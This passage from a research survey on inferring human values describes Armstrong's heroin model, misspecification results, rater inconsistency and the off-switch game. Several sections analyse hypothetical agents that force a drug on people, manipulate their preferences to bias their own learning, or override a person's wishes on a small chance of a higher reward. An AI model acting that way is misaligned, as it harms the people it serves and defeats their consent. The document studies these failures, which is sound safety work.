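Armstrong's strongest reply to Christiano and Taylor uses an agent that has only one model of people and treats a person's reward function as a fixed fact that the agent can't change. Suppose someone says "no" to a drug beforehand and "yes" afterwards. If the agent assumes that people are perfectly reliable, neither "she likes it" nor "she dislikes it" explains both answers. A compound reward, in which she likes the drug if someone has forced it on her, does explain them. An agent that believes this has a good reason to force the drug on her.

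### The heroin model

Armstrong's *Heroin model* gives an example of this. An AI can force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The AI considers five simple reward functions, under which her attitude to heroin is the same whatever the AI does, and 20 compound ones, under which it depends on whether the AI forced the drug on her. The AI assumes she acts rationally on whichever reward function she has.

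At the start, the AI knows little about how people react. It assigns a 45% probability to the human mildly disliking heroin and 45% to her strongly disliking it. Forcing the drug on her scores −1.15 at best and leaving her alone scores at least +1.15, so the AI leaves her alone.

Then, before acting, the AI learns how people behave. After a forced dose they desperately seek more, and without one they make a moderate effort to avoid heroin. Only one of the 25 reward functions predicts both reactions. Under that function, she strongly likes heroin if the AI forces it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing it now scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on her. Everything the AI has learned about her behaviour is true, and more observation won't correct the mistake, because a complicated enough reward function makes any behaviour look rational.

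By the same reasoning, the agent concludes that the person who reports her happiness at gunpoint is happy when someone threatens her. The agent could also tie a preference to something other than the coercion. In the 2016 discussion, Armstrong suggested that the agent might decide that people like heroin whenever some unrelated event occurs, if that event happens to occur only when the agent forces heroin on them.

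In 2020 he made the agent's task harder. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* lists five facts that an AI could plausibly learn about a person:

1. If someone asks her at the start whether she wants heroin, she normally says "no".
2. If someone gives her heroin and then asks, she normally says "yes".
3. Some ways of wording the question at the start would get a "yes".
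4. Some ways of wording it after the heroin would get a "no".
5. The answer at the start is easier to reverse than the answer after the heroin.

These facts are easy to explain if you know that heroin is addictive and that people are suggestible. But an agent that assumes she knows what she wants and reports it correctly has to fit all five facts into her reward function, which then depends on what drugs she has taken and how someone worded the question. Armstrong compares this to adding "epicycles on epicycles". He expects that a reward function with so many conditions will make something terrible look best under at least one of them.

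He also thinks Bayesian reasoning makes this worse. A cruder agent could have a rule to ignore anything people do after someone forces something on them. A Bayesian agent that knows the second fact has to find a reward function that fits it, even if it has never seen anyone take heroin.

Designers can't simply ban compound rewards, because ordinary preferences have the same form. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if she has consented to it, and an AI trying to satisfy that preference has a reason to talk her into consenting. An agent behaves the same way whether hunger is described as a compound preference or as a single one, to eat when hungry. Armstrong concludes that calling a reward function "fixed" rules out very little.

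### Three hypotheses about the drug

The following numbers are not Armstrong's. They extend the drug example, in which giving the drug is worth +5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't. The agent now assigns a 40% probability to people liking the drug, 55% to their disliking it and 5% to their liking it only if someone gives it to them. In that last case, giving it is worth +5 and withholding it is worth 0. The agent assumes everyone has the same tastes, so it can learn from other people's medical records. In each record, the person answers "no" before the drug and "yes" after it.

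If the agent assumes perfect reliability (r = 1), one record is enough to make it certain of the compound reward. People who like the drug would have said "yes" both times and people who dislike it "no" both times, so only the compound reward fits the record. The agent therefore scores giving the drug at +5.

Assuming that people make mistakes slows this down but doesn't prevent it. At r = 0.8, a person who likes the drug gives this pair of answers with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, by making a mistake the first time. A person who dislikes it gives them with the same probability, by making a mistake the second time. A person with the compound reward gives them by making no mistakes, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each record is therefore four times as likely under the compound reward as under either simple one.

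| Records seen | Likes it | Dislikes it | Likes it only if given | Worth of giving the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 35% | 48% | 17% | +0.22 |
| 2 | 23% | 31% | 46% | +1.86 |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 77% | +3.67 |

A single record is enough to make the agent give the drug. A much lower prior on the compound reward would only delay this. Even with a prior of one in a million, nine records would be enough.

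The agent never violates conservation of expected evidence. Before reading the records, it assigned a 1.7% probability to three in a row looking like this, and its expected later score for giving the drug was −0.5, so it couldn't have planned on the result. Its mistake was treating people on the drug as 80% reliable when they all say "yes" regardless of what they want.

Suppose the agent's model includes that fact. The "yes" is then no evidence of what the person prefers, and only the "no" counts. A person who dislikes the drug and a person who likes it only if given it are equally likely to say "no" beforehand, so "dislikes it" stays 11 times as likely as the compound reward. After three records, the probability of the compound reward rises from 5% to 8%, but only because the probability of "likes it" falls to 1%. Giving the drug now scores −4.07. The agent has the same prior and records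 as before, and it still assumes r = 0.8 for anyone who hasn't had the drug.

### Comparing life with the drug and life without it

The calculation also assumes that a person who wants the drug once she has it is better off for having had it. A critic challenged this assumption in the comments on *Heroin model*. Suppose the person's reward function is "if drugged, U1; otherwise, U2", and a second version subtracts 1,000 from U1. She behaves identically under both versions because she doesn't decide whether the AI drugs her. But the AI would drug her under the first version and not under the second. It can't learn from her behaviour which version is right, so its choice depends entirely on its prior.

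Another commenter described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own severe withdrawal symptoms. A person is right to refuse the drug before she has ever taken it, and right to want more once she has. She would still have been better off if she had never started.

To include this possibility in the calculation, suppose the agent splits its 5% evenly between a compound reward that makes giving the drug worth +5 and one that makes it worth −5 because of the withdrawal. Three records still raise their combined probability to 77%, but the +5 and −5 cancel, so giving the drug scores −0.18. No number of further "no" and "yes" answers would change the even split.

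Armstrong replied that an AI needs a way to put different reward functions on a common scale before comparing them, and that the same method might work for the two halves of a compound reward function. In his model, he had taken the person's desperate search for heroin as a sign that her life with it scored highly. The critic asked why the search wasn't a sign that her life without it had become terrible, and Armstrong admitted that this was a good point.

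He gave a more formal account in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. A robot's first move in an assistance game may include a manipulative action, such as drugging the person, tricking her or performing brain surgery on her. Let I be 1 if the robot takes this action and 0 if it doesn't. Left alone, the person follows a policy π₀, which is the best one for her reward function R₀. After the manipulation she follows π₁, which is best for a different reward function, R₁. The robot predicts all of this correctly. Her behaviour as a whole is then

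π = (1 − I) × π₀ + I × π₁

and the compound reward that seems to explain it is

R = (1 − I) × R₀ + I × R₁

R isn't a valid reward function in the standard game, because rewards there can depend only on the current state and actions, and R depends on the robot's first move. If the robot uses R anyway, its first move determines the human's reward function, so the robot has the usual incentive to bias its own learning.

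Designers could extend the game so that rewards depend on the whole history. R is then legal, and the robot is only learning a fact about her. Armstrong has three objections. The first is that the fact is false, since her reward function is R₀. The second is that the robot still manipulates her whenever it expects to score more under R₁ than under R₀, so it chooses her reward function in practice if not in theory. His third objection is the critic's point in general form. Her behaviour fits equally well with

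(1 − I) × (a₀R₀ + b₀) + I × (a₁R₁ + b₁)

for any positive a₀ and a₁ and any b₀ and b₁, so whether the robot manipulates her depends on which of these its prior favours.

This third problem suggests a cure for the second. The designers could choose the constants so that both halves have the same value, which would leave the robot with nothing to gain from manipulation. But they would first have to identify the compound rewards, and Armstrong doubts that this is a natural category. He compares it to the philosophers' puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour that means green before a certain date and blue after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would define green as grue before the date and bleen after it. In the same way, let R₂ be the reverse of the compound, with R₁ applying if the robot leaves her alone and R₀ if it manipulates her. Then

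R₀ = (1 − I) × R + I × R₂

and her real reward function is the one that looks compound. A preference for simple reward functions may not fix this. Someone forcibly injected with heroin looks rather like a machine for stimulating opioid receptors, which is a much simpler thing to model than a person.

The person might also object before the robot acts. Charlie Steiner, a commenter whom Armstrong answers in the 2020 post, thought this made an assistance game different from plain inverse reinforcement learning, because a cooperative human who wanted the drug would signal that she did. Armstrong agreed that the game was slightly safer, since she could say "don't give me heroin!!" But he thought this would make little difference to a very capable AI, which could predict when she would and wouldn't object. He thought it would also learn that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would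 rather avoid, long before it had asked about every case.

### Is it still manipulation?

Shah accepted most of this in his comments on Armstrong's 2020 post. He agreed that any behaviour can count as maximising a complicated enough reward function, so designers need to be careful about the prior and the update rule, and that an agent that considered every reward function while assuming people were rational would be very strange and probably unsafe. But he saw these problems as faults in the prior or the update rule, not as rigged learning.

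The critic of the heroin model made a similar distinction in 2016 and insisted that it was more than semantic. When people hear that an AI manipulates someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, they imagine it trying to make her want the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second, which it already is. The AI in the heroin model needn't behave like that. If addicts demand twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, heroin makes their preferences harder to satisfy, but the AI still counts their desperate pursuit of it as a sign of high reward. Armstrong saw no relevant difference, because replacing someone's hard-to-satisfy wants about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin seemed to him to make her easier to satisfy.

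To tell the two agents apart, suppose the person can't speak, so the agent will never hear whether she likes the drug. A two-model agent expected her "yes" to raise its score. Without that answer, giving the drug has only its value under the prior, which is negative, so the agent withholds the drug. The agent that has read three medical records still scores the drug at +3.67 and gives it to her. It already believes that she will like the drug once she has it, so its decision doesn't depend on her answer.

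The two agents also need different repairs. Preventing an agent from influencing its own learning stops the two-model agent but not the one with the records, which learned from events it had no part in. That agent needs a better account of how drugs affect people's answers, or a prior that doesn't favour the flattering compound reward over the one with withdrawal.

The dispute is therefore about behaviour when the agent can't hear the answer, or when its prior puts a low value on life with the drug. When the agent can predict and hear a "yes" and puts a high value on life with the drug, both agents drug her, and the only disagreement is over whether to call this "manipulation". Armstrong produced what Christiano had said he couldn't construct if the test is a Bayesian agent with one model that forces heroin on people who would refuse it, but not if the agent must do so in order to change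 its own conclusions. Besides the false belief that the human is reliable, the agent also needed a prior that included the compound reward and put a high value on its drugged half.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

If the fault lies in the prior or the human model, more data about people's behaviour can't correct it alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by her reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. To remove any uncertainty about the facts, they suppose that the agent already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. It then has to split this behaviour into p and R.

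Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces her behaviour anyway. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to serve her. An earlier result by Everitt and others shows that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

The usual remedy for problems of this kind is Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any can be:

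- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she is perfectly anti-rational.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these explanations contain almost nothing else. A related proof shows that if a sensible explanation fits, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives another that fits and is about as simple. An agent that preferred simple explanations would therefore have no reason to infer what she wants rather than its exact opposite.

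The last step is to show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify what counts as irrational, though cultures disagree about this and individuals sometimes change their minds. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

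Two accounts of a person's wants can make all the same predictions, yet an agent that acts on them may give her heroin under one and protect her from it under the other. Physicists face a similar ambiguity, because we can also split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, and they manage well enough with a preference for simplicity. But a bad split does less damage in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make all the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to predict.

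In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to an agent that can override a person's behaviour. Suppose the agent considers only one alternative to her real reward function. This is a "twisted" version, which agrees with the real one if the agent leaves her alone and rewards something very easy if it doesn't. The agent gives the twisted version a small probability ε. Leaving her alone is worth the same under both. Overriding her is worth

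ε × (value under the easy reward) + (1 − ε) × (value under her real reward)

For example, suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, overriding her is worth 9.9 under her real reward function, and the easy reward is worth 100. At ε = 1%, overriding her has an expected value of 1 + 9.8 = 10.8, so the agent does it, although it is 99% sure that she doesn't want this. It does so because it hasn't ruled out the twisted reward, much as someone who accepts Pascal's wager acts on a small chance of an enormous prize. The agent doesn't have to assume that people are reliable after an override.

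### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share some of these already, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong gives the example of assuming that the human is biased and has an imperfect impression of her reward function. This is true but not enough, because it doesn't specify how her impression is imperfect, which biases she has, or whether she still counts as the same person after brain surgery.

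Such assumptions also have to allow for good changes in preferences. In the 2020 post, Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to talk her into trying them, but it would be wrong to talk her into trying heroin. To a powerful enough AI, arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing, so he thinks its assumptions have to include people's own judgements about what distinguishes the two cases.

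One possible source of normative assumptions is how a person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and decides to call. She might want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but the calculation differs, and someone who could read it might be able to tell which she wanted. They would still have to know what each part of the calculation referred to, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

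Another approach is to assume that people are nearly rational and learn from data how they depart from rationality. In a 2019 paper, Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan worked on learning people's biases instead of assuming them. Shah discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP (2020).

A third proposal, from an online discussion of these games, deals directly with manipulation. It is to model people as reasoners who may be badly wrong now but will get closer and closer to the right answer unless they undergo "destructive manipulation", which is unlikely to happen by chance. The robot isn't told which of its actions are manipulative. It assumes only that some set S of action sequences is, and that S is small:

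Σ n^(−|x|) < ε

The sum runs over every sequence x in S, n is the number of actions the robot can choose from at each step, and |x| is the length of x. Each term is the probability that a robot acting at random would produce that sequence, so the condition makes accidental manipulation rare. An agent with this model could explain a "yes" after heroin by putting the injection in S, without a compound reward.

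This works best if manipulation takes many steps. If the robot has ten possible actions and chooses at random, the probability of a particular six-step scheme is one in a million, which is below any reasonable limit. But in the drug example there are only two actions, so a robot acting at random would give the drug half the time. If ε is below one half, the agent therefore has to treat the drug as harmless to people's judgement. It would then have to take the later "yes" as a step towards the truth.

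## How far false assumptions about people distort the inferred values

An agent that learns only from old recordings cannot influence the people in them, but it can still misjudge what they wanted. The size of the error depends on which of its assumptions about them is false. It may overestimate their reliability, but its other assumptions can also be wrong.

### Circumstances mistaken for wants

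Steinhardt and Evans list three things that an agent can mistake for a person's values: the actions open to her, the information she has, and her long-term plans. If the agent wrongly assumes that she could have done something, it may conclude that she strongly wanted not to do it. Missing information explains the walk to the closed café, and it may also explain why someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. An agent that reads a person's keystrokes might see her repeatedly forget her passwords and infer that she intends to keep resetting them.

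When a person's mistakes follow a pattern, an agent that treats them as random can misjudge what she values. In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and finishing is worth some amount R, which the agent has to infer. She puts the task off until the last day. One agent assumes that she is rational apart from random error. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only adds a small penalty. After six days of delay, this agent is very confident that R is below 1, meaning that the task isn't worth her trouble. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the agent attributes all her behaviour to random error, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. A second agent also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate,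 and it never becomes confident that the task isn't worth her trouble.

The first agent expects Alice to make mistakes but wrongly assumes they are random. She makes the same mistake every day for the same reason.

A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about her values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work will predict her correctly 99% of the time. A model that correctly identifies her goal could be right every time, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal may bring its accuracy below 99%. Designers who keep whichever model predicts better may therefore keep the one with the wrong values. The best evidence about plans would come from observing one person for a long time, but most available data consists of short snapshots of many people.

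### How much error a nearly correct model can cause

Every human model is at least slightly false, so designers need to know whether a small error in it causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. This compares the real probability of each action, π\*, with the probability that the agent's model gives it, π̃:

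KL(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σₐ π\*(a) × log(π\*(a) / π̃(a))

The divergence is zero when the agent's model of the person matches the person's behavior. In the drug example, if a person's answers are really 80% reliable, the divergence is 0.04 for an agent that assumes 90% and 0.43 for one that assumes 99%. At r = 1, which means perfect reliability, the divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to mistakes that the person does make. This holds for anyone who sometimes makes mistakes, so no guarantee that requires a small divergence can apply to an agent that assumes they are perfectly reliable.

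The first theorem shows that a small divergence between the human model and the person's actual behaviour does not ensure that the agent infers the person's values accurately. It applies where actions lie on a continuous scale, as with steering a car. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every situation and under every reward function. The observed actions are exactly this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

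Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter θ makes her favour low numbers if it is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. She picks 1, so a Boltzmann agent infers that θ is near 1. But suppose also that people with θ very close to 0 wildly overrate a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever pick a number in it, and the agent's model describes them almost perfectly. Yet this bias makes them far more likely than anyone else to pick exactly 1, so the best estimate of θ is near 0. Hong and colleagues admit that this person is contrived, because her bias affects exactly the actions that the agent happened to observe.

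Their second theorem rules such people out and gives a bound:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ\*. The right side contains the divergence under the true reward function, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The bound holds if a single set of reward parameters fits the data best under the true human model, and if both the true and the assumed model are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability has one peak and curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

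With unlimited data, the inferred parameters are the ones that best fit the person's behavior under the false model. No model can predict the person better than the truth does, so replacing these parameters with the true ones lowers the false model's expected log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence between the true model and the false one at the true parameters. Log-concavity means that the same replacement lowers it by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. That squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

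Log-concavity fails if an action can lose its appeal as a reward rises and then regain it. Hong and colleagues find this on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The bound can also be very loose. They show that a wrong assumption about how steeply someone discounts the future causes a divergence of at most a fixed multiple of the error in the discount factor. On one of their test grids, with five actions and a top reward of 3, this limit is 1,200 if the model assumes that each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by 0.98 when the person's real factor is 0.9. The candidate rewards run from 1 to 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9, and the theorem narrows the range of possible error only if c is above about 270.

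The errors were much milder in their experiments. On three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to the future, and small errors in the assumed model of these people came with small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers blended the imitation into its model of the players. But this blending moved the model directly towards the one they treated as correct. A team without a correct model to blend in could improve its own model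 in one respect and still leave the error that most distorts the inferred reward.

### Which false assumptions the standard models survive

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false human models still let an agent with unlimited data infer a correct reward function. They use two standards of correctness: the looser requires the same behaviour to be best under the inferred and true reward functions, and the stricter also requires both functions to rank all other ways of behaving in the same order.

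One comparison is between the optimality model, in which people never err, and two others, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Under maximum causal entropy, people pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as they can.

| Assumed human model | What can be false without spoiling the best behaviour | What can be false without spoiling the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | The ranking is out of reach even if the model is true |
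| Boltzmann | The form of the errors, as long as the best actions remain the most frequent | Only the amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | Only the weight on randomness |

The optimality model is fragile because the agent infers a reward function under which every observed action is best, including the person's mistakes. An agent that uses the Boltzmann model treats her most frequent action as the best one, so it can ignore her lapses. Modelling random error is therefore enough to find what she most wants if she usually chooses it. But the agent infers the strength of her other preferences from the exact frequencies of her choices, and these estimates are right only if her errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

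Under any of the three models, an agent can infer the wrong values if it has a false belief about the person's discount rate or the effects of her actions. Suppose someone takes a reward of 10 now over a reward of 12 one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by 0.8, the later reward is worth 9.6 to her and her choice makes sense. An agent that assumes 0.9 calculates that the later reward is worth 10.8 to her, so it has to misjudge how much she wants at least one of the two. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. However, their standards don't measure the size of an error, so an agent with a slightly wrong discount rate fails them even if it would recommend nearly the right behaviour.

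Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure distance. By that measure, reward functions that score the drug at +0.01 and −0.01 are very close even though they recommend opposite actions, while scores of +1 and +100 are far apart even though they recommend the same one. They add that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, which violates the first condition of Hong and colleagues' bound, and that nobody has established whether human behaviour is normally log-concave. The bound is therefore a reason to improve human models, but designers can't use it to decide when a model is good enough to act on.

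### The short-sighted walker

If people's errors are systematic, an agent can try to model them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tests how much this helps, using simulated people in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 candidate reward functions. The people had eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. Because they were simulated, the researchers knew what each of them really wanted. One agent had an exact model of each person's irrationality, while another used a standard Boltzmann model for everybody. The Boltzmann agent inferred the rewards far less accurately, and could end up further from the true reward than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

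In one of their examples, a walker crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it and two rewards, one near the top and one near the bottom. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann agent assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward is worth at least almost as much as the top one. Her path is not evidence of how the two compare. More noise in the model would make the agent less confident, but its belief would still move in the wrong direction.

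An agent that knows a walker is short-sighted can learn more from her than from a perfect planner. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one either 1 or 0. A perfect planner detours to the far reward in both cases. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth anything to her, so her path reveals which case is true.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function she had, so the agent typically gave the right one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. With a driver who planned three steps ahead, that probability was typically 50%, because she would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

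Noise in a person's choices can also be informative. How often someone picks the worse of two options indicates how much better the other one is, which can't be learned from someone who always picks the better one. An agent that assumes perfect reliability can't use this information. An agent can benefit from modeling a bias even if the model is inexact. In many of the simulations, an agent that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still outperformed the Boltzmann agent, as did one that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. Real people, though, have several biases at once, and the agent isn't told which ones.

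### Options the person never had

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also stocks a cheaper pack with more peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to show what happens when an agent is wrong about the options a person was choosing between. A robot that assumes she compared the two packs will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

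Assuming a lower reliability, to allow for random error, only delays the robot's mistake, as it did with the medical records about the drug. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that she prefers the flashy pack. She considered only one pack, so her purchase is no evidence of her preference, and the robot's confidence should stay at 50%. At r = 1 the robot instead becomes certain that she prefers it. At r = 0.8 its confidence rises to 80%, and at r = 0.6 it rises only to 60%. But if she buys the same pack every week, the robot that assumes r = 0.6 is 88% confident after five weeks and more than 99.9% confident after twenty.

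If she would still have bought the flashy pack after seeing both, the false assumption does no harm. The robot reaches the right conclusion, but with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of false assumptions about a person's options in four grids containing lava. A simulated person showed a robot the best path available to her, and the robot inferred what she wanted while assuming a false list of her options. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. Regret can be negative because a false list occasionally helps.

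| How the robot's list differs from her real options | Is the best path open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| It leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds some | No | 0.23 |
| It leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. Swapping the person's options with the robot's list turns the case in the first row into the case in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both cases are equally likely, and the person would choose the same path from either list, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the mistake is harmless on average but can still do harm in individual cases.

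In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, compared with 1.6 in the row above. In one such case, the person had only two paths, both long and through lava, and she chose the slightly better one. The robot thought she could have taken several shorter paths with less lava. Her choice was worse than all of these, so the robot concluded that she wanted long walks through lava, when she wanted the opposite.

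The paper suggests that robots should err towards assuming too many options. If the robot's list includes everything the person could have done, and she had at least two options, the list also includes something worse than what she chose, which limits how far the inference can go wrong. This doesn't help in the shopper's case, because she had considered only one pack, and adding the cheaper one to the list reverses the inference.

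A small addition to the robot's list of options can also cause high regret in less contrived conditions. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot's list also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot assumed she had rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67. In all these tests, the robot correctly assumed that the person reliably chose the best option she considered, but it was wrong about which options those were.

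### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can know a person's options and still misread why she chose one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

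Rewarding an agent for the means as well as the end can be harmful, as a small example shows. Suppose that reaching a goal is worth 100, the unpleasant step just before it is worth −1, and ordinary life is worth 0. After each success, the agent returns to ordinary life and waits an average of 98 steps for another chance. A full cycle therefore takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. The worst the agent can do is stay at the unpleasant step forever, which earns −1 per step.

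If the inferred reward function scores the unpleasant step at +2 because people so often seek it out, a full cycle earns 1.02 per step, while staying at the unpleasant step earns 2. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. An error of 3 points, where the goal is worth 100, produces the worst possible behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

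A common way of learning rewards can produce this confusion by itself. The agent shows a person pairs of short clips and asks which she prefers. It assumes she compares only the total reward within each clip, but she may also consider what is likely to happen next. If she does, an agent given unlimited comparisons of single steps learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is. In the example above, it would score the unpleasant step at 97 and the goal at 99, relative to ordinary life. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

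In Marklund and colleagues' proof, the agent's assumption about the human's random error is exactly right. The agent misreads the human because it is wrong about what the human is comparing, so a better estimate of the human's reliability wouldn't help. The severe outcome requires an environment with a goal that is hard to revisit and an unpleasant state that is easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues expect many realistic settings to resemble this, but they haven't proved a general version.

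### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the people whose ratings developers use to train language models are less reliable than assumed, because many of their ratings don't reflect preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion from the wording of the question.

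Researchers compared the ratings that each person gave to pairs of similar items in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 under one wording and 0 under another. The evidence on wording in PluriHarms is thin because it rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves decided which of those pairs meant the same thing.

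In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This suggests that the contradictions aren't random, so averaging over more people wouldn't remove their effect. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics and other personal traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily identify inconsistent annotators in advance.

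A model with a single error rate doesn't solve this. If the consistent half are right, an average over everyone is about 6.6 points too low, and adding more similar raters won't correct it. But consistency doesn't prove that they are right. An annotator who scores every prompt at 100 never contradicts herself, and one who reads "harmful" in an unintended sense can apply that reading consistently for years. Developers can't decide which half to believe without an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

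## Deference to a human believed never to err

A person can limit the damage from an agent's wrong inference if the agent shows her its plans and lets her stop them. Whether the agent does this depends partly on how reliable it thinks her decisions are. An agent that thinks she never errs has no reason to overrule her, so the false belief seems useful.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

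A human who never errs lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, and neither of the other options can beat that. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the robot's gain from deferring to her rather than switching itself off. The second is its gain from deferring rather than acting immediately, which is the loss her veto prevents. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good. Her decision is free evidence for the robot, and free evidence never lowers expected value.

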